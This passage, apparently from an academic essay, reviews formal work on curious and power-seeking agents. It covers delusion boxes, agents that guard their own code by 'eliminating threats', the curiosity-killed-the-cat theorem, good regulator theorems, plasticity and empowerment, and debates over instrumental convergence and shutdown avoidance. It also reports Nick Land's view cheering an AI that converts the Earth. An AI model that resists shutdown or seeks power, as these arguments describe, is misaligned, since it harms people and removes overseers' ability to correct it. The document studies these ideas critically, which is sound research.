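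Ring and Orseau mostly offer numbered "statements" with "arguments", and say that they give proofs where they can. They give a short derivation of the inequality for the reward seeker, assuming that the agent has already explored enough to think the box likely. The statement about the knowledge seeker is weaker. Its argument concerns the informed version, which already knows what world it is in, and concludes only that this agent will not use the box "consistently". Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave in much the same way, but do not prove it.

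The argument also assumes an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which knows what a program will print before the program runs. A real agent could use the box to get the results of a huge calculation it has never done. Each line of output would be new to it, and it might learn some mathematics, but it would learn nothing about its surroundings.

### When the world can destroy the agent

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the world, so that events can alter or delete it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged.

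A reward seeker with a delusion box becomes this survival agent. It can give itself the maximum reward forever, so its only remaining risk is losing the code that operates the box. The argument covers only a special case, in which the sole alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" program that earns no reward. The goal seeker is harder to predict. It might pursue its goal without using the box, or it might first look for a safe place to use it. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

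The knowledge seeker also has to protect its code, because it would learn nothing if it became a simpleton. They describe it as "somewhat more timorous" than before. But it can't become a pure survival agent, because staying alive and intelligent doesn't by itself give it anything new to learn. They argue this using a simpler, related agent that scores a point whenever an observation differs from its prediction.

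Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, which is a lot to conclude from the box. The argument does suggest that such an agent, unlike the other three, would stay interested in the outside world, but not that its interest would be friendly. If a goal seeker can make itself safe by eliminating threats, so can a knowledge seeker, which needs to stay intact until it has finished finding things out.

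### Curiosity in the service of reward

Later work mostly uses knowledge seeking as a tool to help reward seekers explore. A reward seeker can follow an information seeker's plans whenever it needs to explore, then go back to collecting rewards.

BayesExp, one such agent, calculates how much information it can expect to gain by exploring. If the amount is above a threshold, it behaves exactly like an information seeker for one effective horizon. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. The threshold falls over time, so smaller expected gains become enough to make it explore.

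Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, make the interruptions random. Their agent is called Inq, for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At every step it considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of them the most informative plan of that length. If V is the information that it expects from an expedition, the probability of taking that expedition's next step is

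the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and ηV

where η is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. For a three-step expedition the ceiling is 1/36. Inq doesn't commit itself in advance, so it has to draw the same expedition three times in a row to complete it this way, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 46,656. This is wasteful on purpose. If long expeditions could lock the agent in, they would keep dragging down its reward forever.

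The prior that Inq starts from has finite entropy, so it has a limited amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every computable environment, with probability 1, its expected reward approaches the best possible from its current situation. BayesExp has the weak form of this guarantee, which allows lapses as long as the average over the agent's lifetime approaches the best. The proof for Inq requires that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted as it ages, and Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent without such a limit could have the strong guarantee. No computable agent can have it across all computable environments, but versions of Inq that consider fewer hypotheses can be run. In 20 × 20 grids, one of these matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling,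 in which an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and acts for a while as though it were true.

The guarantee that an agent will do "the best that is possible from wherever it finds itself" is weak in one respect. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that kills itself on the first step and receives zero reward from then on satisfies it perfectly, because nothing it could do afterwards would earn more.

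### Curiosity killed the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that the problem extends to any agent with the strong guarantee. Their only assumption about the real world, which they call No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to rewards that stay close to the maximum forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

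An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and there is a fixed routine that would cause the event with at least some minimum probability if the agent carried it out in that situation. The event becomes inaccessible once no such opportunity keeps recurring.

The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it presses a red button a hundred times and then never again, although the button stays within reach. Consider a second world that matches the real one in every detail until the 101st press, which brings maximum reward forever. This world is computable, so the guarantee covers it. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it acts the same way in both and never makes the 101st press. By assumption, it is getting noticeably less than the maximum reward in the real world, so it also gets noticeably less in the second, where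 the maximum was available. That breaks the guarantee. An agent that keeps the guarantee must therefore press the button infinitely many times.

If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The only other possible outcome is that the button moves permanently out of reach. Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated" in that case, arguing that an advanced agent in the real world that can't destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. They prove a similar theorem for the weak guarantee, where the opportunity has to recur at a steady rate. These results apply to BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent, even in worlds that contain a heaven.

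AIXI avoids this because it can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives nothing until some unknown step, which may never come, and gives 1 from then on. If the discount factor is 0.9 and there is a 50% chance that the step never comes, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59 on average, against 0.50 for always taking the first. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth less than 0.46. So the agent stops trying, and it may miss a higher reward that begins at step 200. Cohen and colleagues think this behaviour is reasonable, and I can't see a good objection, because nobody who values the agent should want it to have the guarantee that AIXI lacks.

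The theorem is about agents that seek reward, and an information seeker has no reward to miss, so the theorem doesn't contradict the 2013 result that information seekers avoid traps. But the argument from the second world seems to apply to them too. An information seeker is guaranteed to learn the consequences of untried actions in every computable world, and one that stops at a hundred presses can never find out what the 101st would have done. As its other sources of information run out, the little it can still learn from the button becomes more than it can learn anywhere else. It avoids traps in the sense that it sees no value in being inside one, but that won't stop it from testing whether something is a trap.

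### Exploring through a mentor

In response, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, who might be a person, and watches what happens. The more it expects to learn about the world and the mentor's habits, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it pursues reward based on what it already believes.

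They prove that the probability that Mentee hands control to its mentor falls to zero, and that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. It may do better, which an agent that only imitates its mentor can't expect to do. Like Inq, Mentee needs a horizon that doesn't keep growing.

The test of Mentee used 10 × 10 grids where each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, while handing over control on about 7% of steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The test favours Mentee because its mentor had the knowledge that the others lacked, but the design is meant to give the agent access to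 such knowledge.

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it may still generalise badly from what it has seen and reach a disastrous outcome while collecting rewards. Its curiosity is also not open-ended, because it will not investigate a question that no mentor would investigate.

### Everyone else in the environment

None of these results covers what happens to anyone but the agent. Other beings are part of the "environment", which is defined mathematically as something that takes in actions and returns observations and perhaps rewards.

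The curiosity theorem holds for any event, including ones that leave the agent unharmed. If an agent with the strong guarantee keeps getting chances to breach a dam, either the dam breaks or the agent loses the power to break it. Punishing the agent for each attempt wouldn't prevent this, because the guarantee also covers worlds where the next attempt is rewarded.

A pure information seeker has no such guarantee of reward to satisfy, but it has no reason to spare anything it has finished studying. Suppose it could learn 3 bits by watching an unfamiliar animal and 5 more by dissecting it. It would watch first, because a dead animal has no behaviour to observe, and then dissect it. An agent like Mentee might leave the animal alone while a kind mentor is in control, but the proofs don't show that it would do the same when acting by itself.

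## Proofs about seeking knowledge and control together

An agent that wants only control still needs some knowledge to get it. Since the 1950s, theorists have tried to prove how much it needs, first for regulators such as thermostats and more recently for agents that can achieve many different goals. But in 2025 Abel and colleagues proved a limit on how far an agent can shape what it observes while letting its observations shape what it does.

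### How much information control needs

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, starts from a game. (W. Ross Ashby was a psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.) A disturber picks a row of a table. A regulator sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The regulator wants the outcomes to vary as little as possible. If no column contains the same outcome twice, it has to change column with every change of row to keep the outcome the same. With three columns it can do this for at most three rows, so a table with nine rows will produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. Measured in bits, this becomes

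variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

which Ashby called the law of requisite variety. A press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in exposure and distance, for instance, needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives.

However many responses a regulator has, it needs information to choose the right one. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity to carry information. He applied this to dictators, arguing that Hitler's control over Germany, counted as regulation, amounted to only one man's worth. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants ever more of this kind of control has to keep increasing the capacity of the channels through which it observes and acts.

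Ashby also used the law to explain curiosity. Higher animals look for more variety than they immediately need, even though animals survive by keeping disturbances away from the things their lives depend on. He argued that an animal can use information about a danger to block it. For example, a fencer without armour watches the opponent closely, and if this works, the fencer's blood volume stays much as it would have been without the duel.

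But some kinds of regulation need very little information. A tortoise's shell stops most blows without the tortoise knowing anything about them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts another term from the right-hand side for such buffering, and gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law a limited tautology. Ashby himself wrote that the law does not depend on experiment, since it concerns what a table can contain. No invention can get around the law where its conditions hold, but the bacterium suggests that they often don't.

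Ashby argued that a regulator that can hold any chosen outcome steady gives complete control to whoever chooses the outcome. Regulation can therefore support empowerment, even though a regulator holds one outcome steady and an empowered agent can bring about many. When the lamp does the opposite of its switch setting one time in ten, empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the agent could predict each reversal, it would set the switch the other way and have the full bit. The extra 0.47 bits equals the entropy of a one-in-ten event, so here each bit of information about the disturbance adds one bit of control.

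Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that this rate of exchange is the best possible when the aim is to reduce a system's entropy:

entropy removed with measurement ≤ most entropy removable without it + bits measured

Their example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. A controller that can't see the state can't reduce the uncertainty, because both states remain equally likely whether or not it flips the system. If the controller can see the state, it can flip every 1 to 0 and remove the full bit of uncertainty. With a sensor that is right nine times in ten, the system would end up in state 0 nine times in ten. This removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, which equals the amount of information the sensor provides.

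A controller that could reset the system to 0 would need no sensor. Suppose instead that the system is chaotic, and that uncertainty about its position doubles at every step whichever available action the controller takes. The controller must then measure at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. It can collect bits forever without understanding the system any better, because each measurement soon goes out of date.

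Touchette and Lloyd count only what the controller learns about the system's present state. Knowledge that lasts longer, such as which way a switch is wired, can be useful at every later step. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves controllers with memory and learning to future work.

### Whether the information has to form a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that a good regulator must model the system it regulates, rather than just pass information through. They define the best regulator as the one that gives the outcomes the lowest entropy. If a regulator sometimes produces a red outcome and sometimes a blue one in the same state of the system, it could lower the entropy by shifting its choices in that state towards whichever colour is more common overall, or towards either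 if they are equally common. For example, if red and blue each make up half of all outcomes, a shift to 60% and 40% lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97. So the best regulator never mixes outcomes within a state. It may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but this has no benefit. The simplest version picks one action for each state, which makes its action a function of the system's state.

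This function is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely copied the system's state as its output would qualify. He also objects that the proof gives the regulator a perfect view of the state, so it doesn't need to reconstruct it. Conant and Ashby's title claims much more than their theorem proves. They concede that some equally good regulators are not models, only "unnecessarily complex", and they remark that "model" has so many definitions that one could prove "practically any assertion one likes" by adjusting them.

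Wentworth's repair adds a delay, so the regulator must choose what information to store before it learns its task. Similarly, a mechanic might inspect a machine in the morning and answer a question about it from notes in the afternoon. If the question is always whether the machine has fault A, the mechanic only has to record the probability of that fault, but if any question might come up, the mechanic has to record the probability of every fault. Wentworth proves that a regulator must store the equivalent of its full Bayesian beliefs about the system if it decides optimally, stores as little as possible, and might face tasks varied enough that every difference in belief matters to at least one of them. This gives some support to curiosity as a policy, because an agent that doesn't know its future tasks can't safely discard much information.

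*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model, but weakens what counts as a model. It proves that whenever an agent can keep itself or its surroundings within some acceptable range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with its observations. Those beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. The theorem holds for doorstops because the observer supplies part of the model, so it is weak evidence that agents must know much about what they control.

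### Competence at many goals

A stronger result is available for agents that can do many things. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then pull the lever, then find the door open", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to this length, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see how this agent responds to different goals can work out how its world behaves. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, the error in the estimate is at most

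√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half, a perfect agent (δ = 0) reveals P to within 0.1 when its goals have 51 steps, and to within 0.01 when they have 5,001.

The method is to give the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. One could tell the agent to commit either to getting more than k openings from 100 pulls or to getting at most k, and repeat this for every value of k. If the agent switches from "more" to "at most" at around k = 30, the lever must work about 30% of the time, because otherwise a competent agent would have switched at a different value. An observer can therefore infer the probability from the agent's choices, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a model.

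Such an agent can remain ignorant of rare events. When P is 0.01 and goals have 51 steps, the error can be as large as 0.02, so the agent might not know whether the event can happen at all. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at achieving immediate outcomes whatever the value of P, so if it can achieve only those outcomes, its behavior may reveal nothing about P.

An experiment tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

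Richens and colleagues regard this as better evidence than the good regulator theorem, whose "model" could be a rule to take the same action in every state. Their theorem assumes a finite world that the agent observes fully and in which every state is reachable from every other. That rules out traps and death, which caused most of the problems for purely curious agents. The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with the model or wants one. It does show that wide control and knowledge have to grow together in worlds like this. An agent that wants to be able to bring about ever more distant and varied outcomes has to learn ever more about how its world responds, whether or not it cares about learning.

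### Where knowledge and control conflict

Abel and colleagues measure the influence that runs in the other direction, from an agent's observations to its actions. They call it plasticity. For an agent that acts first at every step and then observes, plasticity from the first step onwards is

plasticity = Σ I(earlier observations; this action, given earlier actions)

Each term measures how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. An agent that follows a fixed timetable has zero plasticity. One that repeats the result of the last fair coin toss has 1 bit per step. (The full definition covers any stretch of time and, where several environments are possible, takes the one that gives the largest value.)

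Agents and environments are mathematically the same kind of thing here. An agent takes in the history so far and returns an action, while an environment takes in the history and returns an observation. Swapping the labels turns the formula for the agent's plasticity into the formula for the environment's empowerment. So an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. When the environment is another agent, each one's influence equals the other's openness to influence. If the environment ignores everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is zero, however clever it is.

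The conflict is between the agent's own plasticity and its own empowerment. Take the actions in one stretch of time and the observations in another, which may be the same stretch. Abel and colleagues prove that the empowerment from those actions to those observations, plus the plasticity from those observations back to those actions, is at most the smaller of

(number of observations) × log₂(possible observations)

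and

(number of actions) × log₂(possible actions)

The two quantities add up to the information that the record of actions and the record of observations share, once earlier history is taken into account. Neither record can share more than it contains. (The printed theorem writes the length of an interval from a to b as b − a, but the paper's intervals include both ends, so the number of steps is b − a + 1.)

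In a small example covering steps 1 to 3, each action sets a switch on or off, and each observation shows whether a light is on or off. The three actions and three observations are 1 bit each, so the limit is 3 bits.

- If the agent sets the switch at random and the light always obeys, empowerment is 3 bits and plasticity is 0.
- If the light goes on and off at random and the agent copies its last state, empowerment is 0 and plasticity is 2 bits. It can't reach 3, because the first action comes before any observation and the last observation comes after every action.
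- The agent sets the switch at random on steps 1 and 2. The light obeys on step 1, changes at random on step 2, and on step 3 shows the switch setting from step 2. If the agent's third action copies the random light, empowerment is 2 bits and plasticity is 1.

An agent can't exceed the limit by copying a light that it controls. If it sets the switch at random once, and the light and the agent then copy each other, the whole record contains only 1 bit, which counts as the agent's influence.

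Abel and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a mouse in a corridor of rooms. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in the room it is in. In the room at the far left, a coin flip determines whether the light is on. In each room further right, the lever has more influence over the light, and in the last room it controls the light completely. Suppose there are five rooms, the coin is fair, and the mouse uses the lever to choose "on" or "off" equally often. The "news" in the table is the uncertainty about the light that remains once the mouse knows its own choice, which is the most the mouse could react to.

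| Room | Chance that the lever decides | Control (bits per step) | News (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The two columns add up to 1 bit in every room. The mouse can learn the most from the light in room 0, while in room 4 the light shows it only its own decisions.

### How much the conflict rules out

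Plasticity is a poor measure of knowledge because it depends only on influence over the agent's actions, not on what the agent stores. An astronomer who watches the sky for ten years without acting on what he sees has zero plasticity. Abel and colleagues show that plasticity can reach its limit using an agent that repeats random symbols back to the environment and learns nothing. Even the mouse in room 0 has nothing to learn if it already knows that the coin is fair. Abel and colleagues add a version in which the coin's bias drifts, and the mouse can follow the drift in room 0 but not while it keeps working the lever in room 4.

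More awkwardly, plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment. Consider an explorer who maps a fixed maze and uses the map to get out. The explorer's moves determine everything it observes, so its observations add no information about its next move beyond what its earlier moves already give. Its plasticity is therefore zero, even though it has learned the whole maze and acted on what it learned. If the maze were drawn at random at the start, the draw would count as part of the environment and the same explorer would have some plasticity. Abel and colleagues admit that this may appear puzzling and suggest measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead, but they leave most of that to later work.

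The conflict doesn't disappear if one replaces plasticity with information gain. Write A for the agent's action, S for the sensor reading that follows, and W for the unknown facts about the world, with all probabilities taken from the agent's own beliefs. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(S; A) + I(S; W given A) ≤ H(S)

The first term is the agent's estimate of its influence on the reading, and the second is its expected information gain. The agent learns nothing new from a reading it can completely determine.

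Suppose a switch always determines whether a light is on, but the agent doesn't know whether the switch is wired normally or upside down and thinks both equally likely. When it first uses the switch, it can't predict whether the light will be on or off, so from its own point of view it has no control, but it learns 1 bit about the wiring. After that, it has 1 bit of control and nothing left to learn. Learning and control never reach their maximum together, but the agent gains control by learning first. Abel and colleagues likewise note that their limit applies only when both are measured over the same pair of intervals, so an agent may alternate between phases of learning and phases of control.

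An agent may not even need to alternate between seeking knowledge and seeking control, because control over one thing often helps it learn about another. A chemist who holds the temperature constant learns more about the effect of pressure. With a separate dial for each, the chemist gets two readings per step and the limit is higher, so the chemist can fix one and learn from the other.

The limit also applies only to the influence an agent actually exerts, and an agent can keep its ability to control things while it does something else. In Abel and colleagues' corridor, a mouse in the last room that leaves the lever alone sees what the coin does and could still use the lever at the next step. An agent that wants to be able to control things gives up much less to learn than one that wants to be controlling them all the time.

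The proof establishes that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can't both be at their maximum over the same interval. It doesn't show that the combined goal is incoherent, because the agent can still trade one for the other. If the mouse valued a bit of news and a bit of control equally, it would be indifferent between the rooms. If it valued control slightly more, it would move into room 4 and stay there. Its utility might instead be the square root of its total control plus the square root of its total news, so that each extra bit is worth a little less than the one before. Over a hundred steps, ignoring the time spent walking, it would then score 10 by staying at either end and about 14.1 by spending half its time at each. This mouse would always benefit from more of either, but it would still have a definite best way to spend its hundred steps.

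## Whether a capable mind would want knowledge and control for their own sake

An agent with almost any final goal can use some knowledge and some control. Some people conclude that capable agents will seek both as means, whatever else they want. Others conclude that a capable agent really wants knowledge and control for their own sake, or will come to want them once it is clever enough.

### Useful for almost anything

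In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic drives", meaning, as Bostrom reports, "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These include survival, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

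Even an agent with a modest-sounding goal can benefit from more resources. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could still harvest the rest of the reachable universe for material to build computers that plan the best use of the planet and defences that guard it. Once it can build probes that copy themselves, this expansion needs only one successful launch. Without that technology, or if rivals have already expanded, expansion may not be worthwhile.

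Knowledge is useful in a more limited way. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need to know little itself, and if maintaining knowledge or intelligence takes a lot of resources, it may prefer to have less. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone doesn't make an agent curious, and Bostrom lists scientific curiosity among the values one can't assume a superintelligence will have.

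Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He defends a version that excludes such cases by arguing that denying it has implausible implications. If no highly intelligent agent could have some goal G, then a being with unlimited computing power that wanted G would have to fail at designing a machine to pursue G in our world. So would a human society, even with a million years to work on it and the threat of destruction if it gave up.

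That is a good argument that such agents could exist, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one. Armstrong expects particular teams to build the first AIs using particular methods, so those AIs will cover only a small part of the range of possible goals. He says the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that they can't rely on high intelligence to produce good goals.

### Counting reward functions

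In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the convergence argument. They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and asked how many reward functions make a given action the best one.

Suppose the agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to permanent shutdown, and the right door leads to a room from which the agent can settle forever in state B or state C. The agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so rewards along the way make no difference. If the rewards for shutdown, B and C are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. The agent goes left only if shutdown has the highest reward, so the right door is best for two thirds of reward functions. With 99 end states behind the right door,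 it would be best for 99 in 100.

The argument doesn't depend on the rewards being independent. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards for shutdown and B makes the agent go right. Each function that favours the left door can be paired in this way with a different one that favours the right, so at least half of the ways of assigning any set of rewards favour the right door (ignoring ties). With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them, and four favour the right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for cases where one set of long-run options contains a relabelled copy of another. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, because death leads to a single "game over" state while survival leaves thousands of possibilities.

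A long horizon matters here. If only the next reward counts, the agent compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the room on the right, and each door is the better choice half the time.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward an agent can secure from there, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of ½, and the room on the right has a power of ⅔, the average of the higher of two draws. The ⅔ matches the share of reward functions in the example only because the rewards are evenly spread. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with more power.

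Turner and colleagues' theorems cover only agents that behave optimally in finite environments they observe fully. They only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, and they point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function instead of picking one at random.

### From possible goals to trained agents

Most critics start with the designers' choice of reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the left door leads to 98 of these states, the right door is best for only 2 reward functions in 100. By the same counting argument, most agents would then choose Dreamland.

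If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including whether they will avoid shutdown. Thorstad seems to favor the second answer, and it is hard to disagree. The number of states depends on what someone decides to count as a separate state. The prisoner with ten light switches can choose among 1,024 settings, so if each setting has its own random reward, his power is about 0.999, while the prisoner with the key has a power of only ⅔ over a single step.

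A defender could answer that survival makes possible outcomes that differ in ways agents care about, unlike the sheep. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what agents want, and the theorem was supposed to need no such claim.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's rewards shows how it could easily have turned out. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 ways of shuffling these numbers among the four acts. Yet it isn't luck that he prefers helping, since his upbringing didn't shuffle his values. Training doesn't shuffle an AI's values either, though it can still go wrong. Thorstad supports his optimism by reporting that GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, but what an old model said in a conversation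 is weak evidence about how newer ones act.

His most useful distinction is between what would help an agent achieve its goals and what the agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying every rival if they give even modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

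This defence depends on the agent having other goals. A pure knowledge seeker has none, so it would dissect the unfamiliar animal once it had finished watching it. The objection is therefore weakest for an agent whose only goal is open-ended.

### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what the agent would probably choose. In a one-off choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, but with three or more, it is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance.

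Averaging explains this lean. If an option leads to one outcome for certain, a random agent may love or hate it. If it leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability, the agent's likes and dislikes partly cancel, so the option is less often the best (and less often the worst). When the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in how much random agents value an option is proportional to

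√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for the certain option and ½ for the four-way gamble. By this measure, Gallow suggests, becoming more intelligent may be unattractive, because the agent can't tell what its cleverer self would choose.

One-off choices are a poor test of instrumental convergence, though, since the reason to gain resources is to be in a better position later. In sequences of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later, but none towards resources or cognitive enhancement as such. His agents can also care about how they reach an outcome, so one that likes calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms. He concludes that the biases he finds give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably be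 catastrophic.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability for each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position that offers it, and will accept some risk to get there.

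Information that takes no resources to acquire never shrinks the agent's set of lotteries, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Tarsney's result therefore supports seeking at least this kind of knowledge as a means.

Most real choices give up some options to get others, and in those cases there may be no general answer to which position has more power. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes from three up. With four outcomes, the first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to ½, with ⅙ for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and ⅚ from the second. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes gets ⅓ from the first and ½ from the second.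 To predict which position a random agent will choose, one needs to know how likely it is to be satisfied with many of the outcomes rather than few.

These disagreements matter less if an agent has a good chance of gaining the power to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that almost every agent that maximises expected utility would be inclined to seek that power, unless it is already doing very well or the attempt would require very large sacrifices. So the thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of a single agent far more capable than everyone else than that of one agent among many strong rivals. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he points out that an agent can have power without taking it from others. For example, if everyone sharing a pizza would happily accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each person has absolute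 power over the toppings.

The argument also has a gap at its start, because it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. For Bostrom, it means raising the probability of achieving the goal, which suits a goal with a clear endpoint. This doesn't fit an open-ended goal very well, since an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible can make progress but never achieve its goal.

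### When the means become the end

The philosopher Nick Land, best known for wanting to accelerate technological change, goes much further than Bostrom. He thinks that the drives Omohundro described are the only real final goals, and that the most important is the drive to become more intelligent, which he calls the "will-to-think".

Land first argues that evolution has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating something that was already useful. Human curiosity fits this well, since people whose ancestors explored to find food now read about distant galaxies. He also argues that a mind that puts everything into improving itself will outcompete one that has to spend effort on paperclips.

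Land's third argument adapts a well-known thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent and might change his values in ways he can't foresee, since he would need the extra intelligence to foresee them. Refusing it would mean trusting his present values over a better mind's judgment. Land thinks nobody can give a good reason to refuse, because anyone who reasons about it is already relying on thought. He doesn't claim the result would be safe for people. When Bostrom imagines an AI that converts the Earth into machinery, Land cheers the AI on and urges it only to forget its reward and pursue intelligence instead.

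The pill argument doesn't show that intelligence is a final goal. Suppose an agent can make 1,000 paperclips as it is, or a million if it takes the pill and becomes cleverer, but the pill might also make it lose interest in paperclips. If the chance of that is 50%, taking the pill yields 500,000 paperclips on average, so the agent takes it. This is what Land recommends, but the agent does it for the sake of paperclips. If the chance is 99.95%, the pill yields only 500 on average, so the agent refuses. If the agent has no idea how likely the change is, it has no clear reason to take the pill. Relying on thought to make the decision doesn't commit the agent to valuing thought above everything else.

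The argument from competition is harder to dismiss. A paperclip maker with dangerous rivals has the same reason to improve itself as an agent that values intelligence, and it may put off making paperclips until the contest is over. If the contest never ends, it never makes any, and nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them. So even if Land is right about how minds behave under permanent competition, he could be wrong about what they want. The difference between the two agents would appear as soon as some agent, or an agreement among agents, ended the contest.

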